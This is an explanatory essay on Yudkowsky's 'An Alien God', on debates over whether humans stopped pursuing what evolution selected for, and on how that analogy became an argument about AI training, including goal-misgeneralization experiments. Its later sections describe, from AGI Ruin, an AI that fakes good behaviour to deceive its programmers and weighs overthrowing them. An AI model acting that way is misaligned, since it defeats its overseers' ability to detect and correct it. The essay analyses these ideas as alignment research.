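# Yudkowsky's "An Alien God" and the comparison between evolution and AI training

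## What "An Alien God" says about natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common because their carriers leave more copies of the genes for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and human reasoning, published a short essay about it, *An Alien God*, on 2 November 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He considers what natural selection would be like if we think of it as a designer, and concludes that it would have no mind, could not plan and would not be kind. The essay later moved to LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of the blog, as one of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of posts on how to think. On the site Read the Sequences, which carries the book version, it appears under "The Simple Math of Evolution".

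"An Alien God" criticizes religious accounts of nature and the many people who accept Darwin but still picture evolution as a helpful spirit. It makes no claim about AI. Yudkowsky and others later built on it an argument about AI that depends on a notion the essay mentions only once, the optimization process. An optimization process is any process, with or without a mind, that repeatedly pushes outcomes toward a high score on some measure. Natural selection is one example, and its measure is how well genes get themselves copied.

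Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge quantity of internal numbers. At each step, a computer measures the network's error on some examples and works out which way to change each number slightly to reduce the error. It then makes all those changes together and repeats the process, often many thousands of times.

### Many designers, none of them kind

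Yudkowsky starts from William Paley, the English clergyman who argued that anyone who finds a watch on the ground may infer a watchmaker. Nature is full of things that look made for a purpose, such as a rabbit's legs for running and a fox's jaws for tearing. Yudkowsky grants that a divine maker was a fairly reasonable guess before Darwin, but the apparent purposes conflict. Foxes seem well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits seem well designed to escape them. Nobody who builds a toaster oven puts in one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it out. If the living world was designed, it looks like the work of several designers who disagreed, which Yudkowsky, half joking, calls rather good evidence for Hinduism over Christianity.

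Nature doesn't look like the work of a kind designer either. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars with a sting, and their larvae then eat the caterpillars alive. Darwin wrote that he could not persuade himself that a good and all-powerful God had created such a thing on purpose. The wasp could numb its prey as well as paralyse it with almost no loss of fitness. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. They will have no more calves, so if they have also stopped being of any use to their relatives, a quick death or pleasant dreams while dying would not reduce the spread of their genes. Evolution has provided none of these mercies. Yudkowsky writes that the elephant's case would be easy to argue, except that "there's no one to argue with".

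### What a gene has to do to spread

Yudkowsky complains that many people say "evolution" the way others say "God". His example is the X-Men films, where a single mutation lets the character Storm throw lightning bolts, as if evolution put purpose into living things and a bigger mutation put in more. He answers that there is no Evolution Fairy who looks over nature from outside and promotes the genes that would be a good idea. A trait spreads only if it causes more copies of its own genes to appear in the next generation.

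Yudkowsky thinks the chief merit of that rule is how much it excludes. He quotes the biologist George Williams on the many people who suppose that rattles grow on rattlesnakes' tails for the benefit of humans. The theory rules this out because a gene for rattles can become common among rattlesnakes only by helping the rattlesnakes that carry it, perhaps because large animals learn not to step on them, or because the rattle draws an attacker's attention away from the head. Someone who can explain every outcome equally well has no reason to expect one over another, and so learns nothing when one happens. If evolutionary biology could explain a toaster oven as easily as a tree, it would be worthless. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that a structure formed solely for the good of another species would destroy his theory.

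The arithmetic behind the rule is simple, and it shows how much a modest advantage can do. Take moths in a sooty city, where dark wings hide a moth from birds. Suppose that each dark moth leaves four surviving young and each pale moth three, that the young always resemble the parent, and that the city starts with ten of each. The fitness of the two variants, in the plainest sense of the word, is 4 and 3. After one generation there are 40 dark moths and 30 pale ones, so the dark share is 57%. After *n* generations it is

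4ⁿ / (4ⁿ + 3ⁿ),

which gives 64% after two generations, 76% after four and about 88% after seven, when 163,840 dark moths face 21,870 pale ones. The pale moths have multiplied more than two-thousandfold in that time and have lost ground anyway. Real cities run out of room for moths, but a limit that falls on both kinds alike leaves the shares as they are. A far smaller edge works too, only more slowly: with an advantage of 1%, the same climb from half to 88% takes about 200 generations.

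Having young is only one way for a gene to get copied. Yudkowsky's other case is a gene that makes its carrier give up one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. At first sight the gene should die out, since its carriers lose by it. But a full brother has a one-in-two chance of carrying the same gene, inherited from the same parent. From the gene's side of the ledger the cost is 1 and the expected gain is half of 3, or 1.5, and so the gene spreads. The English biologist W. D. Hamilton put this in general form in 1964: such a gene gains ground when

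*r* × *B* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost to the giver, *B* the benefit to the relative, and *r* the relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. (Cost and benefit have to be in the same currency, which in the end means surviving offspring.) For a half-brother *r* is ¼, the expected gain falls to 0.75, and the same sacrifice no longer pays. Inclusive genetic fitness is the measure that takes in both routes: how well a gene spreads, counting copies passed on through its carrier's offspring and through relatives whom the carrier helps.

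This rule mostly resolves the earlier puzzles. Foxes and rabbits work against each other because there are as many separate "evolutions" as there are breeding populations. Fox genes compete with other fox genes, and rabbit genes with other rabbit genes, and nothing weighs the interests of both species together. The wasp doesn't anaesthetise its prey because only traits that help genes make more copies of themselves become common, and sparing the prey pain doesn't do that, even if it does the wasp no harm. Yudkowsky describes the process as "like water flowing downhill, and equally benevolent".

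He also warns amateurs against imagining how they would have arranged nature and then looking for a reason why that arrangement would have increased fitness. Natural selection does not arrive at its results that way, so their predictions fail. Five days later he devoted a post to this warning, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, about biologists who had expected predators to evolve restraint in breeding to spare their prey. By the counting rule, this should not normally happen, because a fox with a gene for small litters leaves fewer copies of its genes than its neighbour does, even if small litters would benefit foxes as a whole.

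The experiment Yudkowsky presented as decisive evidence is in doubt, though. The biologist Michael Wade bred beetles in groups and selected the groups with the fewest members. According to Yudkowsky, the adults responded by eating eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports in *Deep atheism and AI risk* that he didn't find this result in the paper Yudkowsky cites. In the paper's chart, beetles from the low-population line ate *fewer* eggs and larvae than the control beetles did, and about as many as beetles selected for large groups. Carlsmith saw nothing about female larvae in particular, but allows that the result may come from another paper. The theoretical argument against foxes evolving restraint doesn't depend on the beetles, since it follows from counting copies. But the claim that selecting for small groups produced cannibalism rather than self-control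 shouldn't be repeated as a finding unless another paper supports it.

### Taste buds and the backward retina

The essay's remaining examples concern natural selection's lack of foresight. Yudkowsky suggests that a human engineer would have made taste buds that tracked what the body needed, so that cheeseburgers tasted delicious to the starving and lettuce to the overfed. Selection could not prepare for people being overfed. Calories were reliably scarce where humans evolved, so genes for loving calories spread, and people still love them in a world full of cheap food. This is one of several human wants that no longer reliably serve fitness. In his account, living things are shaped by what survived and reproduced in the past, regardless of what it would have been prudent to favour.

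His second example is the human retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye. Its light-sensing cells lie at the back of the sheet and point away from the light. The nerve fibres leave from the front and have to pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which creates a blind spot where there are no sensing cells. Squid and octopuses, whose eyes evolved separately, have cells that face the light and no blind spot. Yudkowsky writes that to an engineer the human version "looks simply stupid". Selection cannot correct it because no single mutation both turns the cells round and reroutes the nerves. A mutation that only turned the cells round would leave the animal blind, and it would not survive to pass the mutation on.

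The claim about how good the retina is and the claim about how it came to be that way have not held up equally well. Some biologists still agree with Yudkowsky that the retina is poorly designed. Lents (2023), in *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina*, defends the inverted retina as an example of poor design, while granting that vertebrate eyes have refinements that those of squid and octopuses lack. The inversion does have a drawback, because light has to cross layers of nerve cells and blood vessels, and some of it scatters on the way.

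However, the scattering does less harm than the layout suggests. Long support cells run through the retina and carry light to the sensing cells, much like optical fibres. Yong (2009), in *Living optic fibres bypass the retina's incompetent design*, concluded that the eye has a major structural flaw but also a good way round it. A later experiment, which one of the researchers described in Scientific American, tested the idea on guinea pigs, which are active by day like humans. The team shone light of 27 colours through guinea pig retinas while scanning them with a three-dimensional microscope. The light gathered into narrow columns that continued from layer to layer, whereas scattering alone would have spread it out. Green and red light, to which human eyes are most sensitive, travel through the support cells better than blue. The excess blue light spills over to the neighbouring rods, which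 detect dim light.

The vision scientists Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson go further in *Is our retina really upside down?* (2022) and dispute that the arrangement is a blunder at all. An eye needs some distance between its lens and its sensing cells to focus an image. In a vertebrate eye, the nerve cells that process the image fit within that distance, whereas a squid's eye needs extra room for them behind the sensing cells. The space saved matters a good deal in a very small eye, such as a young fish's. So "stupid" seems the wrong word for the inverted retina, which has both costs and benefits. It is far from obvious that an engineer free to redesign it would turn it round in every vertebrate.

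Yudkowsky's other claim, that selection can only alter what is already there and only by steps that each work, has held up better. Two recent accounts of the eye's origin rely on it. Oomens (2024), in *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling*, starts from a flat patch of light-sensing cells that face outward. The patch can begin to detect the direction of light by either sinking into a cup or bulging outward. If it sinks, the cells still face the light, and the result in time is an eye like a squid's. If it bulges, it becomes a dome and then a transparent ball on a stalk, with cells all over its surface. Light that enters the front of the ball crosses it and strikes the cells on the far side from behind. Once a dark layer has grown over the outside of the ball, this is the only light those cells receive, and the animal has an inverted retina although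 nothing has flipped. Oomens calculates that about 73% of the cells end up in the rear half, where this kind of eye needs them.

*The Strange Origin of The Human Eye* (Öz, 2026) reports a model with a different starting point, by Nilsson, Baden, George Kafetzis and Michael Bok. In their model, a worm-like ancestor began living in a burrow about 600 million years ago and lost the light sensors on the sides of its head but kept a cluster in the middle. When its descendants returned to active swimming, the left and right retinas developed from that single median eye. No fossil of the creature exists, and the researchers reconstructed it from living species. Oomens's model is also hypothetical, but it begins with a pair of patches, so the two can hardly both be right about the beginning. In both, though, the modern eye's layout comes from the tissue an ancestor happened to have.

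The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a better example than the retina of plainly bad design that selection has never corrected. In mammals it runs from the brain down into the chest, loops around a large artery and returns to the throat. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long.

A more basic challenge concerns foresight. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, point to formal results that link evolution to learning theory, the mathematics of how a system can use past experience to do better in future. Mutations are random, but their effects on a body depend on how it grows, which is also heritable. Suppose that for a million years animals with well-matched front and hind legs have done best. Lineages in which the same genes control both pairs will then produce fewer lopsided young, and when a change of climate favours longer legs, their mutations will tend to lengthen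 all four together. Past selection has in effect stored a regularity of the world in how the animal develops, somewhat as a trained neural network stores regularities from its examples and can then handle new ones.

Watson and Szathmáry offer this as an opinion about what the results might explain, and Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016) published a response, *Evolution and Learning*, in the same journal later that year. Even if the opinion is entirely right, it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's main point. A lineage that has "learned" in this sense does well when the future resembles the past, but it still cannot accept a loss now for a gain later, as rebuilding the retina would require. The essay can easily give the impression that selection always searches blindly among arbitrary changes and is no better at it after a billion years than at the start, and that impression should be qualified.

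### Nearer to a god than to noise

Yudkowsky spends most of the essay arguing against a designer, but he thinks the theologians who insisted on a creator had a better point than the people who once believed that life could simply happen, with mice arising from straw and dirty shirts. An eye or a wing is a fantastically unlikely arrangement of matter that needs an explanation. Chance alone cannot provide one, because each random trial starts afresh. Mutation is random, but selection keeps the mutations that happen to work and builds the next ones on top of them, as it did with the dark moths, whose small advantage compounded. Over millions of years, even a slight correlation between a gene and the number of its copies adds up to something very powerful, which Yudkowsky places closer to a god than to "snow on a television screen".

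Yudkowsky then lists what natural selection shares with the God of the theologians. It has no body, it acts everywhere in nature, it is billions of years old, and nobody made it. But it also has no mind, its parts work against one another, much of its work is poor by human standards, and it isn't nice. He calls it an alien god because it is unlike any person, and he compares it to Azathoth rather than Jehovah. Azathoth is the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, who burbles at the centre of the universe to the piping of flutes. Yudkowsky is cheerful about the discovery because humans can outwit such a creator, and he would rather have that than be somebody's pet.

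## Did evolution fail to make humans want what it selected for?

Natural selection favours genes only by how well they spread. It also produced the human brain, which can reason towards almost any goal, and people use it to get music, friendship, status, chocolate and sex without pregnancy. Yudkowsky discussed this mismatch between what evolution selected for and what people want in two essays within a fortnight of "An Alien God". Several later writers have objected that he misdescribes the mismatch, or that it hardly exists.

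### Old wants in a new world

The first essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (11 November 2007), takes its title from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. They wrote in 1992 that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its carriers reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. They think it is useful to ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how well that mechanism matched the need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, when most of human evolution took place. They think it is a mistake to ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. She has the mechanism because of selection on her ancestors, and it still makes her like salt whether or not that now helps her reproduce.

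Yudkowsky adds that the cause of a trait is separate from its consequences. People have a sweet tooth because a long line of their ancestors liked sugar, ate apples and had children. Today a person with a sweet tooth may eat too much chocolate, gain weight, have fewer dates and so have fewer children, but their taste buds don't change in response. Likewise, a Phillips screwdriver won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because the purpose of turning screws existed only in its designer's head.

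One early commenter thought that this confused "how" with "why". Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, maximizes its chances of winning by executing instructions. On this view, animals maximize their *expected* fitness, and their expectations are sometimes wrong. Another commenter replied that such a loose theory is compatible with anything an animal does, including a teenager's suicide. The chess comparison also counts against the objection, because Deep Blue calculates how good its position is and picks moves accordingly, whereas people choosing a dinner or a partner do not normally calculate the spread of their genes.

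### Why selection did not produce a fitness reasoner

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (13 November 2007), Yudkowsky imagines a creature with only one want, to spread its genes, which works out everything else from that. It would not need hunger, since it would know that the starving leave no offspring. It would not need curiosity either, if it knew that inquisitive ancestors had left more descendants. It would have sex only to conceive. A grandmother would mind her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family, and would then kill herself. Tooby and Cosmides had thought goals like "maximize your fitness" were "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". Yudkowsky thinks the creature is possible in principle, but that natural selection had no way to produce it.

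An animal that set out to maximize its inclusive genetic fitness would "fall flat on its face" unless it knew a great deal. Inclusive genetic fitness, which counts help to relatives as well as offspring, is a twentieth-century concept, and biologists have only recently begun to understand everything that contributes to it.

The other obstacle is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant results. An animal cannot foresee that sugar eaten in autumn will become fat that keeps it alive through winter to mate in spring and have young in summer, but it can notice that an apple tastes good. The pleasure comes right after eating, and over many generations animals that felt it tended to have more young, so genes for it spread. Sweetness is a proxy in the sense that it went along with having more young in the past, and the animal now wants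 it for its own sake.

When human ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding, which took only a fairly small change to the brain. Replacing those separate wants with a single goal and a library of facts would have meant rebuilding the whole mind at once. Selection cannot do that, just as it cannot turn the retina around. Humans therefore kept their many separate wants, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

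Yudkowsky's plainest example is contraception. Human brains make sex pleasurable whether or not it can lead to a child. For most of the past, limiting the pleasure to sex that could lead to a child would have done little to increase reproduction, because people who wanted sex usually had children. People then invented ways to have sex without children, and many who understand evolution well still use them. Yudkowsky is glad of this. He wouldn't want his descendants to fill the galaxies with efficient replicators.

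### The moth breeder

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI and psychology, thinks the argument goes wrong at its first step, the claim that evolution optimized humans for fitness. He argues that evolution selects for particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. One gene sets the colour and comes in a light and a dark version. Moths with two light copies are light, moths with two dark copies are dark, and moths with one of each are in between. The breeder has 100 moths and breeds all of the light ones, three-quarters of the in-between ones and half of the dark ones. Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

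| Moths | Number | Share that breeds | Breeding moths | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 36 | 100% | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Mixed | 48 | 75% | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Dark | 16 | 50% | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| All | 100 | | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

At the start, the moths carry 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the light version has a frequency of 0.60. In the next generation it has 5,400 copies out of 8,000, or 0.675. Its fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45, and that of the dark version is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. The breeder only wanted light moths and never thought about fitness. If the breeder had wanted dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness, because fitness only measures which version did better.

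Sotala then replaces the breeder with hungry birds, and the equations stay the same. He concludes that evolution selects for dark wings in a sooty city and for pale ones when the air clears. The target keeps changing and can even reverse. Bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote kill off their rivals. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so strains that make only the antidote take over, followed by strains that make neither. Making the toxin then gives an advantage again. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, but when every bush has become a tree, they all shade one another and bear less fruit than before.

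On this account, selection favoured a mixture of wants in humans, such as wanting sex, wanting children, and wanting to look after children. People still have all of these wants, and which ones prevail varies with culture and circumstances, as it always has.

The AI researcher Leo Gao replied in the comments that a moving target is not unusual. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Early in training, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, might learn a trick that beats weak opponents. Once its opponents learn to defend against the trick, it no longer earns a reward, even though the reward was always for winning. Sotala answered that the bacteria are a different case, more as if AlphaGo were rewarded first for winning and later for losing. That comparison seems mistaken, since making a toxin and not making it are both ways to survive,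 and which one works depends on the neighbours, much as the right move in Go depends on the opponent.

Another commenter made the same point with fur. Animals that move from a cold place to a warm one face selection first for long coats and then for short ones, but a gene for "long fur in the cold, short fur in the heat" would have done well throughout. Gao also thought that the breeder's choice of colour determines fitness, whereas with the birds, the surroundings determine which moths survive, and their colour spreads as a result. Reproduction therefore describes what selection favours in nature better than any particular colour does.

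Sotala is right that "evolution selected humans for fitness" is shorthand, and Gao grants this. But the case for a mismatch requires only that people's wants stay the same while the effect of those wants on reproduction changes. Sotala accepted this in the discussion, but objected to the stronger suggestion that human behaviour no longer has anything to do with what selection favoured.

### Small families before the pill

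Sotala also argues that the desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a newborn needs years of care, and that parents have long limited their families by means other than condoms. This disputes the history that the contraception example can suggest, in which people wanted sex, sex produced children, and condoms broke the link. He draws on anthropologists' accounts of South American foragers. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three per family, and one field study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Farmers, whose children can work from an early age, tend to have larger families than foragers do. People also still want children. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 78% either had children or wanted them.

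This refutes the simple story about condoms, but infanticide among foragers may often have increased fitness. A mother who can carry only one small child through the forest may raise more children in the end by abandoning a newborn than by trying to keep two. A rich couple who stop at one child because they want to travel, however, could raise several more. Gao made the related point that the old drives remain but now lead to fewer children.

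### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell argues the opposite of Yudkowsky's view in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023). There are about eight billion humans and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so humans have made more than ten thousand times as many copies of their genes as their nearest relatives. If intelligence tended to turn a species against reproduction, Cannell would expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that died out because they stopped breeding, and nobody has found any. He adds that some people deliberately pursue something like fitness, and cites the old nobility's concern with bloodlines. In a later exchange, *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, he explained that by success he meant only avoiding extinction or something close to it.

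The commenter TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not genes that become numerous. The dark version of the gene in the breeder's moths went from 80 copies to 2,600, yet its share fell from 40% to 32.5%. TekhneMakre's example is a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms every member of the species, carriers included. Suppose carriers always leave 10% more young than the non-carriers beside them, but once every animal has the gene, each leaves only 0.9 surviving young on average. The gene still takes over, and the population then shrinks by a tenth every generation. A gene with the reverse effects would disappear, even though the species would be more numerous with it.

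Cannell replied that populations and species compete too, so a gene that ruins its species eventually disappears with it. They do, but TekhneMakre thinks that competition between genes within a population accounts for the vast majority of selection. The existence of eight billion people shows that human wants have not been a disaster for human genes, but it doesn't show that any given person wants to leave as many descendants as possible. Another commenter noted that the people with the most freedom to choose their family size tend to choose small families. Selection may eventually spread whatever makes people want more children, but that correction would mean that present wants fall short of what selection favors.

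### Lasting things and heritable traits

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, widens the measure further in "Have we really forsaken natural selection?" (2023). She grants that people who cared about spreading their genes would use today's wealth to have fifty children each. But she argues that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever comes into existence and lasts, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains. She thinks humans are doing astonishingly well by that standard, since they may one day spread through the galaxies.

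The writer Gwern Branwen answered that selection rewards relative fitness and will favour individuals even if they are driving their own group to extinction. Another commenter pointed out that survival and expansion are useful for nearly any goal, so it is no surprise that humans want them. Meeting a standard is also very weak evidence of what people want if a rock can meet it too.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, posted on LessWrong by peralice in January 2026, makes a narrower objection. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that people may care about passing on some of their traits but hardly care about genes. Peralice argues that this confuses "gene" as a unit of heredity with "gene" as a stretch of DNA. If selection favoured DNA molecules as such, cells would be full of spare copies of the genome, which would take almost no resources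 to make. Cells aren't full of copies because selection spreads heritable traits, so a person who wants to pass on traits already wants what selection favours. Most people want there to be future people much like themselves, so peralice considers humans "somewhat" aligned with selection.

The distinction is sound, and it rebuts the easy argument that nobody loves their DNA. It does less to show that people try hard to spread their traits. A commenter on the post judged that humans are doing "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum" at producing babies. The post suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have led to fewer people, because it would have left less time for the work that led to industry. The commenter doubted that anyone could measure this.

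### What is left of the claim

In "Humans aren't fitness maximizers" (2022), Soares had already tried to separate two claims. The weak claim is that people do not literally optimize for genetic fitness and regularly give up some of it for other things. The strong claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness, the future would not be very good. Evidence about human families is relevant to the weak claim but cannot settle the strong one.

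He tests the weak claim with two offers. In the first, someone will remove your enjoyment of beautiful scenery, install a mechanism that does the same work for your genes more efficiently, and make sure you are no less attractive to possible mates. In the second, you die now, and something made from your atoms spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms allow. Anyone who wanted fitness above all would gladly accept both offers, but hardly anyone would. Soares also asks whether parents would stop loving children who gave up their genomes for silicon. The point about heritable traits weakens that test, since such children might keep their parents' traits. Adoption is a better test, because people love adopted children who inherited nothing from them.

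The weak claim therefore holds, with some corrections. Selection left people with many wants. Some, such as the love of children, are still closely tied to reproduction, while others, such as the taste for sugar, can now work against it. Even people who understand what selection favoured seldom rearrange their lives to leave more descendants. But it is an exaggeration to say that humans have abandoned what selection favoured, and modern contraception alone did not create the gap between what people want and what would leave the most descendants.

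## How the example of evolution became an argument about AI

Writers who use human evolution as a warning about AI usually tell it as a story. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Natural selection favoured genes only for how well they spread.
2. It produced humans, who want many other things. Most of these went along with spreading genes when humans evolved.
3. Technology later let people get some of those things without spreading their genes, and many people took the chance.
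4. Gradient descent likewise changes a neural network only to improve its score on the training objective, whatever the network comes to pursue as a result.
5. A very capable AI will have options that it never had during training.

Conclusion: such an AI may skilfully pursue something its developers did not intend.

The steps about humans hold once they are corrected to meet critics' objections. The conclusion is modest because it is only about what may happen. Yudkowsky now argues for a much stronger conclusion, that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and the example of evolution is not enough by itself to establish that.

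### Bottle caps and red doors

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its technical vocabulary. Earlier writers, thinking about humans and evolution, had used the term "optimization daemons", and Hubinger and colleagues wanted one that made programs sound less like people.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" begins by distinguishing what a system was optimized to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Most neural networks that classify images are like the cap. A planning program, however, compares possible plans and picks the one that scores best by a goal stored inside it.

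Gradient descent could produce a network that plans in this way, even if no programmer asked for one, because planning helps with the task. Gradient descent would then be searching through possible networks, while the network searched through possible plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the training objective. (They take "mesa" as the Greek opposite of "meta", meaning below rather than above.) Inner alignment is the problem of making the system's goal match the training objective, and outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective that matches what the programmers want.

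Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to a door or to a red object, and in either case it will get there competently.

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their example from outside computing. Plants mostly rely on fixed responses that selection has tuned, but human brains also plan, so people can do things with no precedent in evolution, such as building computers or deciding to have no children. The paper doesn't rely heavily on this example. In a footnote, they call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" that they do not expect to stand up to intense scrutiny. A single case proves that something can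 happen but gives very little evidence of how often it does.

### The only case we know about

Yudkowsky puts far more weight on the example of evolution. *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 16, he argues that training hard on an exact objective doesn't create an AI that keeps pursuing that objective in new circumstances. His example is humans, who don't pursue inclusive genetic fitness even though natural selection optimized for little else. He stresses that this is "the only case we know about" in which such a process produced general intelligence.

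He also argues that we should expect the same result again, because a search with limited resources stops at the first solutions it finds that score well, and those are unlikely to have the objective as their goal. *The Problem* (2025), a short statement of the case from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. But it argues that the similarity that matters is that both find simple solutions that barely work and then build on them. Researchers can test this claim about how searches behave on neural networks without settling anything about humans.

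In item 15, Yudkowsky expects a fast gain in an AI's abilities to break many safeguards at once, and he compares this to the rise of modern humans, which he says took roughly 50,000 years. Farming came some 40,000 years in, and even then, he thinks, human wants still served reproduction well enough. Contraception and other advanced technology arrived in a burst near the end, along with much faster cultural change, and many of the things that had kept human wants aligned with reproductive fitness failed at about the same time.

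Foragers were limiting their families long before modern contraception, as Kaj Sotala's examples show, so at least one of the breaks was old and gradual. One case is also too few to establish a pattern of timing. Yudkowsky expects some readers to object that gradient descent is too different from evolution for the comparison to carry over, and he answers that they are ignoring the only observation anyone has. That observation deserves some weight, but with only one, we should be quite unsure what the second will be.

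### What chapter 4 of the book needs besides evolution

The longest popular version of the argument is chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether anyone watching early humans could have foreseen ice cream, or sucralose, which tastes like sugar without the calories. They then imagine a company, Galvanic, that trains an AI called Mink, and describe several ways Mink's preferences might turn out. They conclude that there is no simple relationship between what developers think they are asking for, what training rewards, which preferences the AI develops, and how it satisfies them once it has more power.

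Evolution plays a smaller role in the chapter than it seems to. Together with some examples of odd behaviour in existing AI systems, it supports the claim that the link between an AI's training and what it wants is complicated and that nobody understands it well. Yudkowsky and Soares call the surprises in that link "complications". The claim implies that alignment is not trivial. If every complication showed up early and had an easy fix, their warning would be only that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies".

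The strong conclusion also requires that some complications be hard to spot, that some be hard to repair, and that others appear only after an AI has learned and deliberated for a long time, reflected on and corrected its own thinking, or built new AIs. The chapter gives a few examples of complications that are hard to spot but does not argue that they are hard to repair.

*AGI Ruin* discusses in more detail the faults that appear only in later, more capable AIs. Yudkowsky's example in item 13 is an AI that deliberately behaves better than it otherwise would in order to deceive its programmers. Only a fairly capable AI could do this, and he guesses that about half of the serious problems will first appear even later. Item 14 concerns an AI's choice whether to overthrow its makers. An AI can seriously consider that choice only when it expects to win, and by then the developers cannot safely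 observe what it decides. He expects that training against a harmless imitation of the situation would produce a patch that would fail in a superintelligence.

So a critic can accept the whole ice cream example and still reject the claim in the book's title. William MacAskill replies that developers, unlike evolution, can test and inspect what they are making. His reply mostly bears on whether they can find and fix complications. However, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for a general audience and did not clearly separate these steps of the argument, so it is understandable that some readers thought evolution was supposed to prove the whole case.

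### The agent that ran past the coin

Experiments can test the modest conclusion. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives 10 points, and nothing else gives any. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot memorize a route, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

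The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

Their formal definition has to separate this from mere blundering. It compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. One, *p*_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal or other, averaged over possible goals. The other, *p*_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is a mere device following some fixed rule, averaged over possible rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation and, on average over its paths,

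*p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ).

An agent that runs expertly to the wrong place has kept its ability, unlike one that falls into a pit or gets stuck.

The agent didn't seek out the coin and ran straight past it, but its score can obscure this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent had become better at avoiding monsters and lava.

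When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from another team, who found that placing the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

This fix was harder to apply in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, and enlarged the region in later runs. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often away from the corner by then. A developer who knew to vary the cheese's position would still have had to guess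 how much to vary it.

Their game with keys and chests comes closest to the human case. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test, keys were twice as common as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys earned it nothing. Keys had been useful only for opening chests, but the agent had come to pursue them regardless, much as people came to pursue sweetness.

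Langosco and colleagues mention evolution as an illustration and give two general reasons for such results. A proxy is often simpler to learn than the real objective, and it often gives feedback sooner. A learner with limited experience may even earn more of the true reward by pursuing the proxy, as Singh and others had noted earlier. This is close to Yudkowsky's explanation of why hunger served animals better than reasoning about their descendants would have.

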